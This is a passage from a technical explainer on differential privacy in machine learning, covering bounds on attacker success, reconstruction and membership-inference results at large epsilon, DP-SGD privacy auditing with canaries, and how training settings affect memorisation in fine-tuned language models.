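Kulynych and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to know whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000. (This is only an illustration, because the census does not ask about diseases.) They report an advantage of less than 0.001 points, which fits the tighter formula for yes-or-no secrets. The baseline in that formula is 99.99%, because an attacker who guesses "no disease" for everyone is right that often, and the release almost never gives strong enough evidence to make "yes" the better guess. Using 1/10,000 as the baseline in 1 − f(baseline)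 would instead give an advantage of about 1 point, if the curve is close to a Gaussian one with the same 52-point maximum (μ of about 1.4).

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for an attacker who mainly wants to find the people who have the disease. At μ = 1.4, a test that wrongly flags 1% of healthy people could flag up to 18% of those with the disease. Among a million people, it would flag 18 of the 100 who have the disease and about 10,000 who do not. A flagged person would have a 0.18% chance of having the disease, about 18 times the 0.01% rate in the whole population, but nearly everyone flagged would be healthy.

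### Many targets, uneven priors and near misses

The bounds so far concern one person. A company that trains a language model on customers' emails may also want to know how many customers' details an attacker could recover. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to any number of targets. Each target can have a different prior, and a guess can count as correct if it is close, such as an age within two years of the true one.

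Let p be the chance that the attacker's guess would fit a target by luck. When δ = 0, the chance that it is right, given the model, is at most

e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p).

This formula is the odds bound for membership inference, applied to a different event. Seeing the model multiplies the odds that the guess is right by at most e^ε. For many targets, Swanberg and colleagues imagine flipping one biased coin per target, where the formula gives the probability of heads. The chance of recovering at least a given number of records is no higher than the chance of getting at least that many heads. Suppose there are 100 targets, the attacker has a 10% chance of guessing each one without the model, and ε = 1. Each coin then lands heads 23% of the time. The attacker can expect at most 23 correct guesses instead of 10, and has at most about a 5% chance of getting more than 30.

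Swanberg and colleagues' formula uses the baseline chance that the attacker's own guess is right. Balle and colleagues use the baseline for the best available guess, which can hide the risk to unusual people. If 20% of customers choose the same password, Balle and colleagues' bound at ε = 1 is 54%, which does not rule out an attack that often recovers passwords only one person uses. In Swanberg and colleagues' formula, at the same ε, a guess with a one-in-a-billion chance of being right can improve only to about 2.7 in a billion.

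When δ is above 0, the bound must also allow for failures of the ε guarantee. Swanberg and colleagues also give a version for the full trade-off curve, whose baseline is the chance that the best available guess is right. For one target and μ = 1, it limits the attacker's success to 69%, 8.8% and 0.33% at baselines of 1/2, 1/100 and 1/10,000. The 69% limit matches the best possible attack, so no valid bound could be lower in that case. This version improves less on 1 − f(baseline) as the baseline falls.

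They applied their bounds to three kinds of secret that might appear in a language model's training data:

- **Random nine-digit numbers**, each with a one-in-a-billion baseline.
- **Nine-digit passwords**, for which they assumed that a few choices are very popular, as real ones are. People have used "123456789" about 43 million times.
- **Names in emails** from the collapsed energy company Enron. They estimated how guessable each name was by asking how well it fitted the surrounding text according to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI.

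They then calculated how small ε must be to limit the advantage for the most guessable secret of each kind to 5% of the largest possible gain, with δ = 10⁻⁵. The limits were 17.8 for random numbers, 2.37 for names and 0.25 for passwords, and they differ because of the assumed distributions. By the formula above, an ε of 0.25 implies that about 18% of people share the most common password, and 2.37 implies a baseline of about 0.5% for the most predictable name. At ε = 1, the bound on guessing the most common password rises from about 18% to 38%, while a typical password stays almost as safe as before. Random numbers are convenient for experiments, but a model that protects them at ε = 10 may offer no provable protection to people whose secrets are common.

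To test whether real attacks come near the bounds, Swanberg and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD on 100 planted secrets. Each secret was one of ten newly invented tokens, rather than a real password or name, drawn with probabilities scaled down from the three distributions. The attacker knew those probabilities, saw only the final model, and chose the likeliest token. For comparison, the researchers also simulated an ideal attacker who saw the secrets themselves with Gaussian noise added.

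For evenly distributed secrets, the ideal attacker almost reached the bound. It fell further short for the password and name distributions, so the bound is probably too pessimistic for uneven priors. The attack on GPT-2 came close to the ideal one at ε = 1, where neither could reveal much, and at ε = 100, but did much worse at ε = 10. One likely reason is that the attacker did not see the intermediate models, which the guarantee also covers.

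When a secret is easy to guess, the bound on an attacker's success rate may be too high to be useful, even at a small ε. In a separate test on noisy statistical tables, Swanberg and colleagues tried to recover the sex of 100 people in data modelled on a US survey. Guessing from the other known attributes, without the tables, was right 56% of the time. With tables released at ε = 1, their attack was right 65% of the time, and the bound allowed up to 84%. Without the 56% baseline for comparison, a 65% success rate would look like a serious leak.

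### Why the records have to be independent

The proof for many targets covers them one at a time. Each step assumes that the attacker knows the earlier targets' records, then evaluates the probability that the guess about the next person is right. The formula assumes that this probability was still p before the attacker saw the model, which is true only if the earlier records contain no information about the next one.

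Infectious disease breaks this assumption, as *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* points out. If ten members of a household tend to be infected together, then knowing whether nine of them are infected nearly reveals whether the tenth is. All ten records also push the model in the same direction. A guarantee for one record limits their combined effect only to a factor of e^(10ε), which at ε = 1 is about 22,000, compared with 2.7 for a single record.

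The single-target bounds avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker already knows everyone else's record. The attacker's baseline then includes whatever the household's other nine records imply about Jane. The bounds remain valid, but a hospital that estimates the baseline from how common the disease is in the general population will underestimate Jane's risk.

### Very large ε

Reconstruction attacks have failed against models whose ε seems too large to offer protection. Swanberg and colleagues cite experiments in which DP-SGD blocked leading reconstruction attacks at ε values from 100 to a billion. Kulynych and colleagues cite two works, including *Reconciling Privacy and Accuracy in AI for Medical Imaging* (2024) by Alexander Ziller and colleagues, as evidence that models with ε above 10 still resist practical reconstruction.

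*Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2022) gives an example of such a failure with chest X-rays. The attacker tried to rebuild a training image from a model that one participant in a joint training project had shared. The rebuilt images showed no visible trace of the originals at any privacy budget tested. At ε = 10, the weakest privacy setting, the researchers also ran classifiers on the rebuilt images to look for information that the eye might miss. The classifiers guessed the patient's sex no better than chance and were wrong about age by around 19 years on average.

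Low baselines can explain some of these failures. By the e^ε × baseline formula, ε = 10 protects secrets with more than 14 bits of uncertainty, and an exact X-ray has far more than that. An approximate copy is easier to guess, so a proof for this case would need to define "close enough" and estimate how often a generic chest X-ray would qualify. At ε = 100, the secret needs more than 144 bits, which is still plausible for a detailed image. At ε = 1 billion, it needs more than 1.4 billion bits, or 180 megabytes. Almost no training example contains that much, so the formula offers no protection. The attacks that failed at this ε may have been too weak or too sensitive to even a little noise, and a better attack might succeed.

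Membership inference also tends to fail at large ε, and a low baseline cannot explain this because the attacker starts at even odds. Lowy, Li and colleagues, in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*, look at what the attacker knows about the other records. Their attacker has a list of 2n people and knows that the developer trained on a random half of them, but not which half. To detect Jane, the attacker therefore has to allow for all the ways the rest of the half could have been drawn. Lowy and colleagues define a second privacy parameter, ε̃, for this attacker. It bounds how much more likely any outcome is when Jane is in the chosen half than when she is not, averaged over the possible selections of the other people. The attacker's accuracy is at most 1/(1 + e^(−ε̃)), and ε̃ is never larger than ε.

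The risk can be much smaller than the worst-case ε allows. In one simulation, a procedure chose a central point for six numbers, with a worst-case ε of about 28.5. For neighbouring datasets drawn from the actual list of people, the largest ratio of output probabilities corresponded to an ε of only 5, because nobody on the list was as unusual as the worst case allows. The attacker's uncertainty about the other records reduced this further, to ε̃ = 2.14. Most of the reduction therefore came from the data being ordinary. An ε̃ of 2.14 still permits 89% accuracy, so the protection is modest. In another simulation, with extreme outliers on the list, a procedure with ε = 10 had ε̃ of about 0.12, which limits accuracy to 53%.

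These limits are proved only for small problems. The simulations either choose a central point for six records or average 100 records, and none involves a trained neural network. The averaging simulations also set δ to 0.01, which is 1/n for 100 records, and a δ that large could allow a procedure to publish one record outright. Lowy and colleagues acknowledge that the weaker guarantee also does not add up predictably over several releases, because each release may reduce the attacker's uncertainty about who is in the data. They use ε̃ to interpret differential privacy and advise against replacing differential privacy with it.

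The same increase in ε can affect membership inference and reconstruction very differently. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, studied synthetic data, which are artificial tables generated by a program to resemble a real one. The attacker has the synthetic table, knows a few facts about a real person, such as age and sex, and predicts that person's other attributes. They tested six differentially private generators with ε from 0.1 to 1,000 and scored the attacks with an accuracy measure that gives more credit for rare values.

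On a table of US adults, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score of three attacks by between 5.7 and 11.4 points, depending on the generator. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, and for three of the six generators this change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. With MST, a generator that reproduces the relationships between pairs of columns, one attack scored 16.0 at ε = 0.1, 24.1 at ε = 10 and 25.4 at ε = 1,000, compared with about 10 for always guessing the most common value.

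Golob and colleagues attribute the plateau to the generators, each of which can represent only certain relationships in the data. Once the noise is low enough for a generator to capture those relationships, reducing it further reveals little more to an attacker. They describe the plateau as an empirical finding that differential privacy does not guarantee. A more expressive generator with the same ε could leak more.

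Much of what the attacks recovered was also true of people outside the data. Golob and colleagues repeated the attacks on people from the same population whose records were not in the generators' training data. Averaged over all the methods they tested, including ones without differential privacy, one attack predicted whether a person had a high income with a score of 69.6, compared with 50 for guessing. The score was only 4.1 points lower for people outside the data, so most of the attack's success came from general patterns, which differential privacy is not designed to hide.

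Membership inference, by contrast, kept getting stronger up to ε = 1,000 on two of the same generators, including MST, according to earlier work that Golob and colleagues cite. They suggest this is because membership is a single bit, which small traces in the output can still reveal after the broad patterns have stopped changing, whereas reconstruction has to get many attributes right. A cancer clinic has to keep membership itself secret, so the plateau in reconstruction does not justify a large ε.

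## How close do measured attacks come to the guarantee?

A privacy accountant gives an upper limit on a training procedure's true ε. Researchers can find a lower limit by attacking trained models and working out the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. This test is called an audit, and the lower limit is called the audited ε. The guarantee is exact if the two limits meet. A large gap means that either the guarantee is pessimistic or the attack is weak, and researchers can't tell which from the audited ε alone.

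### How an audit works

A basic audit of DP-SGD goes like this:

1. Choose a dataset and a canary, which is a record planted for the test. It might be a blank image, or a photo of a dog labelled "ship".
2. Train many models on the dataset alone and equally many on the dataset plus the canary.
3. Score each model by its error on the canary. Models that trained on the canary tend to have a lower error.
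4. Choose a threshold, guess that the canary was present whenever the error is below it, and count the true and false positives.
5. Put confidence limits on the two rates, because a lucky run of guesses could make the attack look better than it is. The auditor needs a lower limit on the true positive rate (TPR) and an upper limit on the false positive rate (FPR).
6. Convert the limits into an ε. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

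ε ≥ ln((TPR_low − δ) / FPR_high).

Guesses that the canary was absent give a second bound of the same form, and the auditor takes the larger of the two, or zero if both are negative. An auditor who tries several canaries has more chances to get a high bound by luck and should use stricter confidence limits. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) uses five canaries per attack and four confidence limits per canary, so splitting a 5% allowance for error evenly would leave 0.25% for each of the 20 limits.

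In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) ran 1,000 trials of an audit on models trained at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ to classify small photos. The canary was an ordinary photo. The attack had a true positive rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, which would give an ε of ln(1.7/0.2) ≈ 2.1. But two false positives are too few to estimate a rate reliably. With 97.5% confidence in each limit, the true positive rate could be as low as 0.99% and the false positive rate as high as 0.72%. Those limits give ln(0.99/0.72) ≈ 0.3, in line with the audited ε of 0.31 that Nasr and colleagues report.

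The number of trials also caps the ε that an audit can certify. If an attack makes no mistakes in n trials, its true error rate could still be about 3.7/n, so the audited ε cannot exceed roughly ln(n/3.7).

| Models trained with the canary (and as many without) | Highest ε a perfect attack could certify |
|---|---|
| 200 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 | 7.9 |
| 100,000 | 10.2 |

Certifying ε = 8 this way would take about 22,000 trained models and an attack that never fails. Even a few dozen training runs are usually too expensive for a large model.

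### From a wide gulf to a close match

Early attacks were far less successful than the guarantee allows. In *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice*, Jayaraman and Evans (2019) attacked models trained on 10,000 records with ε between 0.01 and 1,000. They gave the attacker those records mixed with 10,000 others. Against a small neural network trained on photos with ε = 1,000, their stronger attack had a true positive rate 40 percentage points above its false positive rate. Even at ε = 10, the guarantee allows a gap of 99.99 points.

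In the same experiments, the network lost about half of its accuracy at ε = 10 and nearly all of it at ε = 1, even with the tightest accounting Jayaraman and Evans tried. They concluded that the formal bound was too weak to matter at any ε that left a usable model, so the practical value of the noise lay in its effect on realistic attackers. They also warned that "attacks only get better". Their own attack was simple and compared each record's error with the average training error, although some records are much harder to learn than others.

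In 2021, Nasr and colleagues tested increasingly powerful attackers to learn whether the gap between measured attacks and the guarantee came from a loose guarantee or weak attacks. The weakest attacker could only query the finished model about an ordinary record. On handwritten digits, it did no better than chance, perhaps because the digits look alike. Stronger attackers could craft the canary, see every intermediate model, change the canary during training, or insert a gradient directly. The strongest could also choose the rest of the dataset, and its attack matched the stated ε of 2. Better accounting therefore cannot lower ε for DP-SGD in general unless it assumes a weaker attacker.

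That match depended on a dataset that was empty apart from the canary. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) came close to the stated ε on ordinary datasets with only two training runs. They made two changes to the method.

Their first change was to audit the trade-off curve instead of the (ε, δ) pair. At μ = 1 (ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵), the best attack with a 10% false positive rate detects 38.9% of members. From these rates, the usual formula gives an ε of ln(38.9/10) ≈ 1.4, even after unlimited trials. To reach 4.4, the auditor would need to measure a false positive rate of about one in two million. But an auditor who knows that the curve is Gaussian can calculate μ from any point on it, with the formula that Gomez and colleagues use, and then convert μ to ε = 4.4. In one of their tests, the Gaussian method needed 1,000 observations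 to reach the stated ε, compared with 100 million for the usual formula.

The other change was to collect observations at every training step. The canary is a gradient that is zero in every coordinate except one, where it equals the clipping norm. At each step, the auditor computes two noisy gradient sums, one with the canary and one without, and measures how far each points in the canary's direction. After rescaling, the results follow normal distributions centred on 1 with the canary and 0 without it. The auditor can therefore get thousands of observations from the training steps instead of training thousands of models. The auditor then combines the steps using the composition rule for Gaussian DP, under which T steps with parameter μ₀ each have a total parameter of μ₀√T.

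### What hiding the intermediate models achieves

An attacker might have this much access in federated learning, where participants compute gradients on their own devices and exchange model updates. A hospital that trains a model on its own computers can keep the intermediate models secret and compute all the gradients itself. Outsiders then see only the final weights or, if the hospital offers the model as an online service, only its answers to queries. The standard accounting produces the same guarantee with or without this secrecy.

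Whether keeping the intermediate training steps secret improves privacy depends on how often a record affects training. In a simplified case, the gradients do not depend on the current parameters and every record takes part in every step. The final model after T steps then reveals only the sum of the noisy gradients. The noise in that sum has standard deviation σC√T, where C is the clipping norm and σ is the noise multiplier.

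If Jane's record has a non-zero gradient at only one step, it shifts the sum by at most C, so μ = 1/(σ√T). Someone who saw every step would have μ = 1/σ, so with 100 steps, hiding the intermediate models makes μ ten times smaller. But if her record shifts the sum by C in the same direction at every step, the total shift is TC and μ = √T/σ. The composition rule gives the same μ for someone who sees every step, so in this case hiding the intermediate models does not reduce μ.

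*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) reports the same pattern in experiments. When the auditors inserted a crafted gradient at every step, hiding the intermediate models did not improve privacy. When they inserted it less often, the audited ε reached the stated ε only with large batches and a loss function designed to help the attacker. This suggests that tighter guarantees may be possible when the gradient is inserted less often.

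Theorists have proved such guarantees for convex models, such as logistic regression, whose error has no separate valleys where training can get stuck. If the error is also smooth and the learning rate is small enough, a gradient step never moves two versions of a model further apart. The effect of Jane's record therefore cannot grow after the step that used it, while later steps keep adding noise. Theorists call this privacy amplification by iteration. Jason Altschuler and Kunal Talwar showed in 2022 that, under these conditions, more steps need not increase the privacy loss. In a neural network, a small early difference can grow because it can change the gradients of all the other records. As of 2021, Nasr and colleagues knew of no comparable proof for deep networks.

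Audits have also come fairly close to the stated ε with a more realistic attacker, who plants one fixed image and sees only the final model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes the best audits in several settings, including this one, as within about 30% of the guarantee. Some of this closeness comes from auditors choosing starting weights that make training as sensitive as possible to the canary, a practice explained in *Optimal Guarantees for Auditing Rényi Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Kim, Varshney and Alabi, 2026). This is a fair test of the guarantee, which covers any starting weights, but it overstates the risk from a model trained from ordinary ones.

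Statistical shortcuts also raise the audited ε. Many auditors choose the threshold that works best on a set of models and then measure its success on the same models. Nasr and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the resulting bound is technically invalid. Many also assume a Gaussian curve where it may not hold. Modi and colleagues prove that random sampling of batches can break this assumption, and so can hiding the intermediate models. They audited 1,000 models trained on handwritten digits at ε = 10, with a blank image as the canary:

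| How they computed the audited ε | Result |
|---|---|
| Gaussian curve, threshold chosen on the same models | 4.01 |
| Gaussian curve, threshold chosen on a separate half | 2.31 |
| No assumed curve, threshold chosen on the same models | 1.44 |
| No assumed curve, threshold chosen on a separate half | 0.89 |

Only the last figure is a fully valid lower limit on ε. It is very conservative because the separate half contains only 250 models trained with the canary and 250 trained without it, so even a perfect attack could certify an ε of only about 4.2. The true ε for this attacker could be well above 0.89, but the audit does not prove that it is.

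### Many canaries in one training run

In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski proposed an audit that requires training only one model. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and trains the model. The auditor then guesses which canaries were included, skipping any that are too uncertain. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) explains how to convert the number of correct guesses into an ε. When δ = 0, the auditor can do no better than if each guess were independently correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

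Suppose an auditor guesses whether each of 100 canaries was in the training data and gets 90 right. At ε = 1, each guess would be right at most 73% of the time, so 90 correct guesses would be extremely unlikely. With 95% confidence, this result rules out any ε below about 1.6. Even 100 correct guesses would rule out only values below about 3.5.

This saving in computation has drawbacks. The bound is not tight even for simple Gaussian noise, and when δ is above 0 it needs an extra allowance that grows with the number of canaries. A later version by Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues gives a tighter bound by auditing the trade-off curve. The canaries also take up part of the training data, and unusual ones can make the model less accurate. Modi and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled photos in one run at ε = 10 and obtained an audited ε of only 0.20.

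Better canaries bring audited values closer to the guarantee. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports values several times higher than those from earlier one-run canaries on image models, although the improvement was less consistent at ε = 1. For a stated ε of 4, *UniAud* (2025) reports that the best earlier audits reached about 1.3 without access to the training steps and about 2.2 with it. Its own one-run method exceeded 1.3 and approached 2.2, while saving at least 1,000 training runs.

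### Language models

The evidence is thinner for language models, which cost too much to train thousands of times. Auditors usually work with fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller and often more sensitive dataset. Choosing canaries is also harder than with images. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) explains that bizarre text leaves the strongest trace and so tests the worst case, while text that resembles the private data better reflects the risk to the people whose data is actually there. It proposes having a language model write the canaries at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The auditor can then produce many canaries without using any privacy budget to read the private data.

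*UniAud* also includes tests on language modelling, but the figures of 1.3 and 2.2 should not be applied to large language models. At ε = 10, Swanberg and colleagues' attack on GPT-2 fell well short of an ideal one. Google found that VaultGemma reproduced none of the tested training passages, which is reassuring about copying. However, this finding does not provide an audited ε, because Google did not compare models trained with and without particular passages.

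### A filter that defeats the audits

In August 2026, Modi and colleagues showed that a small change to DP-SGD can reduce the audited ε to almost zero without changing the proved ε. At regular intervals during training, their method scores every example and drops those with the highest scores. The usual score is the largest entry in the example's gradient, which tends to be high for outliers. In the main image experiments, the method dropped five examples per class after each pass through the data, removing up to 10% of the data in total.

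The privacy proof still holds when outliers are dropped, even though removing one person might change who else counts as an outlier, because each score depends only on the example and the current noisy model. Suppose two neighbouring datasets have the scores {9, 7, 5, 3} and {7, 5, 3}. Dropping the highest score from each leaves {7, 5, 3} and {5, 3}, which still differ by one record. The same argument works for any number of dropped examples, so the datasets remain neighbouring at every later training step and the accountant's ε remains valid.

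The table gives the audited ε at a stated ε of 10, with 400 models per audit. These figures use both statistical shortcuts, which tend to make the leak look larger.

| Canary | Handwritten digits: without filter → with filter | Photos: without filter → with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled image | 2.45 → 0.69 | 0.47 → 0 |
| Image altered to fool a classifier | 3.03 → 0 | 1.14 → 0.07 |
| Image built along the data's least common direction | 3.46 → 0 | 2.93 → 0 |

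Accuracy fell by about 1.5 points or less in 24 of 25 comparisons across datasets, models and budgets. The exception was a model of shopping records, where accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.1%.

Modi and colleagues offer two explanations. Filtered training may really leak less than its ε suggests, or the audits may have a blind spot.

Several results suggest that the filter improves privacy. The researchers tried to design a canary that would escape the filter, but the filter removed it from training after an average of at most 17 of the 100 passes through the data. They also checked whether dropping outliers exposed the remaining examples. Even the most detectable of these leaked much less than the canary had without the filter. A plausible explanation is that a record removed early can no longer influence the model, and later noise masks some of its earlier effect.

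Other results show that the filter can be useless or harmful against an attacker who knows how it works. When the attacker could insert gradients, 500 copies of a canary kept just below the filter's threshold gave an audited ε of 27.26 with or without the filter. In another attack, two groups of gradients cancelled each other out until the filter removed one group and exposed the other, raising the audited ε from 4.43 to 27.26. These figures are for hundreds of planted records together, so they do not contradict the stated ε of 10 for one record. The cancelling attack also could not be reproduced with images.

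The audited ε values of 0 are also weak evidence that the filter improves on ordinary DP-SGD. For one of the photo models at ε = 10, the strict statistical method gave an audited ε of 0 even without the filter, so it could not show any improvement from adding it.

The filter probably protects the kind of outlier it removes, at least when the attacker sees only the final model, but it seems nobody has yet shown how far this protection extends to other records. The filter can also disadvantage unusual people, because the model may never learn from their data. In a test with coloured digits, it removed every example from minority groups that made up 0.5% of their class. When the minorities made up 25%, it removed 3% to 4% of their examples, compared with about 1% of the majority's.

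### What an audit can establish

A valid audit gives a lower bound on ε. If that bound is above the stated ε, the code or the proof contains a mistake, and audits have exposed faulty implementations this way. A low audited ε does not show that a model is safe.

In an example from Melis and colleagues, an attack on an image classifier trained by ordinary methods, without privacy noise, gave an empirical ε of 2.37, and a less demanding version gave 1.11. The model has no privacy guarantee, although many developers would be pleased to report either number. The label "empirical epsilon" can also mislead, because the final value their software reports under that name is the upper end of a confidence interval, not a certified lower bound. An audited ε also doesn't necessarily track how much a model has memorised.

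Audits that plant nothing in the training data need an extra assumption. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes one for companies that cannot easily alter their training data. A second model, which can be an earlier version of the one under test, generates alternative labels for real records, and the attacker tries to tell these from the labels used in training. As in any audit, a weak attack makes the leak look too small. But this audit also assumes that the generated labels resemble real ones. If they are recognisably artificial, the attacker can succeed without any leak, and the estimate of the leak may be too high.

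*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) argues that researchers test privacy defences that lack proofs with weak attacks and neglect the most vulnerable records. The paper examines HAMP, a defence that disguises how confident a model is in its answers. Its attack ignores confidence and checks only whether the model still gives the right label when the image is shifted or flipped. Modi and colleagues reproduced this attack on HAMP with mislabelled photos, and it detected 28.5% of the planted members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The same attack detected 0.95% against their own filter without privacy noise.

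This criticism applies to audited ε when someone treats it as a substitute for the proved value. If a hospital's model has a stated ε of 4 and a valid audit gives 0.31, the true ε lies between the two. A stronger attack could raise the lower figure without any change to the model, so the hospital should still plan its release around 4.

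## Why can two models with the same ε leak different amounts?

When a developer adds Gaussian noise once to a statistic, the stated ε and δ fix the noise multiplier σ, and σ fixes the whole trade-off curve. More noise means a smaller ε and less risk from every attack. In DP-SGD, different values of σ can give the same ε, because ε also depends on the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. A developer who uses larger batches or trains for longer can keep the same ε by adding more noise at each step. The developer can also change the learning rate without changing ε, because ε does not depend on it.

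### Memorisation at a fixed ε

In *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025), Hu, Wu and colleagues measured how much these choices matter for language models. They fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-2 on about 33,500 Enron emails, and two sizes of Llama-2, an open model from Meta, on profiles of fictional authors. At each value of ε, from 1 to 16, they tried between 15 and 75 combinations of batch size, steps and learning rate, and chose σ to reach that ε. They kept only models with at least 90% of the best model's improvement on unseen text, because a model that learned nothing from the fine-tuning data can't leak it.

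The secrets in the emails were 13 strings, such as a name followed by phone numbers. One measure, the adversarial compression ratio, is the string's length divided by the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model produce it, so a higher score means stronger memorisation. Another measure is how many times in ten attempts the model completes the string exactly when given its start. In the profiles, the secrets were the genres of 52 authors. Hu and colleagues asked each model what genre an author writes in and counted the secret as revealed if the right genre appeared in any of ten answers.

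At ε = 8, some Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters revealed more than 80% of the genres, while others revealed few. These models were trained on a dataset enlarged with three paraphrases of every entry. Before fine-tuning, the model guessed 13.5% of the genres correctly.

Chance differences between training runs explain only part of the spread. For the smaller GPT-2 at ε = 8, the compression score had a standard deviation of 0.41 across combinations of settings and 0.19 across repeated runs of the same combination. At ε = 1, both figures were 0.06. The smaller ε narrowed the range of outcomes and lowered average memorisation. The range was wider for larger models and for data that repeated the secrets more often.

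### Which settings raise memorisation

Hu and colleagues fitted a linear regression of the memorisation score on the logarithms of the three settings. All the coefficients were positive and statistically significant:

| Setting | Smaller GPT-2, emails, ε = 4 (compression score) | Llama-2 7B, profiles, ε = 16 (share of genres revealed) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.13 | 0.029 |
| Number of steps | 0.37 | 0.048 |
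| Learning rate | 0.51 | 0.068 |

The two columns use different scales but show the same order. On the emails, doubling the learning rate raised the score about four times as much as doubling the batch size. The regression assumes a simple relationship that may not hold exactly, and Hu and colleagues use it mainly to see which settings matter most.

Larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates are also the usual advice for improving accuracy at a fixed ε. A developer who follows it will tend to choose a model that memorises more, and can't tell this from ε. But accuracy and memorisation do not always rise together. In one series of GPT-2 models, Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003, which increased both memorisation and the error on unseen text, the latter from 2.87 to 3.08.

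They turned the regression into three rules for choosing between models with the same ε:

1. If one model has a smaller batch size, fewer steps or a lower learning rate, and none of the three is higher, expect it to memorise less.
2. If two models have the same learning rate and process the same total number of examples, prefer the one with larger batches and fewer steps. For example, prefer 125 steps of 4,096 examples to 250 steps of 2,048.
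3. If the product of batch size, steps and learning rate is the same, prefer the lower learning rate.

In nearly all the tests, each rule was better than guessing at predicting which of two models leaked less, including at values of ε not used in the regression. The main exception was a test at ε = 1 in which almost no model completed any secret, so there was little difference to predict. Hu and colleagues also combined the rules into a procedure for picking one model from a pool. If the rules left more than one candidate, the procedure took the least accurate. In almost every setting, the chosen model memorised less than both the most accurate and the least accurate model in the pool. The tests used the same two model families and kinds of data as the regression, so the rules may work less well elsewhere.

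More recent evidence also suggests that training settings can matter more than ε. In *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on simulated security-scan records. They planted 20 identifiers, such as network addresses, ten times each. They ranked each identifier against 100 similar ones by how well the model predicted it, and converted the rank to a score from 0 to 6.7 bits. An identifier the model had never seen would score about 1 bit.

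Without any privacy noise, the average scores ranged from 3.5 to 5.0 bits with batches of 4 and about 2,400 updates. With batches of 32, about 300 updates and a compressed version of the model, they fell to between 1.2 and 3.2 bits. Adding DP-SGD at ε = 8, and then tightening it to ε = 2, made no further statistically significant difference.

Kapelinski and Kreutz attribute the fall to the smaller number of updates. When they stopped the original training after 300 updates, they reproduced 66% to 132% of the reduction, depending on the model. However, with batches of 4, those shortened runs processed only about 1,200 records instead of 9,600, so the models also saw each identifier less often, and the comparison does not separate this effect from that of fewer updates. Clipping and random sampling may matter too. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* notes that they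 can change memorisation even when the noise is zero.

### Do the models have different true ε values?

Hu and colleagues suggest that models with the same stated ε may differ in their true ε. The privacy accountant calculates the stated ε for an attacker who sees every intermediate model, but Hu and colleagues tested memorisation using only the final model. Hiding the intermediate models can protect some training runs more than others.

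To check this, they audited GPT-2 models trained with seven combinations of settings, using canaries made from newly invented tokens. The audited ε varied between combinations, but at a stated ε of 8, its rank correlation with the compression score was −0.13 (1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order). Its correlation with the error on unseen text was much stronger, at −0.71, so more accurate models tended to have a higher audited ε. This is probably because the audit uses the model's error on the canaries, and a model that learns better in general also learns the canaries better.

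This result does not rule out the explanation. Seven combinations are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and an audited ε is only a lower bound, so the true ε values could still correlate with memorisation.

The learning rate needs a different explanation, because it cannot affect what the attacker assumed by the accountant learns. That attacker knows the learning rate and sees the model before and after each step, so they can recover the noisy gradient exactly by subtracting one model from the other and dividing by the learning rate. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) makes the same point about an attacker who knows the training parameters. In *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026), changing the learning rate had no substantial effect on the audited ε at a stated ε of 8 under any of three auditing methods.

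A likely reason for the conflict with Hu and colleagues' results is that a low learning rate leaves the model close to its starting point, so prompting it returns little of the training data. But the learning rate scales the signal from Jane's record and the noise by the same factor, so a low rate may be much less of an obstacle to an attacker who can compare the weights directly.

### Privacy profiles that cross

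Two training runs can also have the same ε at one δ but different values of ε at every other δ. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with three simulated runs that all satisfy ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁶, each on 180,000 examples in batches of 4,096.

| Steps | σ | Average number of batches that include a given record | Approximate highest accuracy of membership inference at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.80 | 3 | 61% |
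| 500 | 0.96 | 11 | 64% |
| 2,000 | 1.43 | 46 | 66% |

The last column uses a standard approximation for long runs, μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), and the accuracy limit Φ(μ/2). The approximation is least precise for the shortest run.

The three privacy profiles meet only at the chosen (ε, δ) pair. The 2,000-step run has the largest ε, and so the weakest guarantee, at a larger δ, but the smallest ε at a smaller δ. Hu and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed the batch size instead of the number of steps. They leave the reason open, but point out that older accounting formulas would have given all the runs the same profile, hiding the difference.

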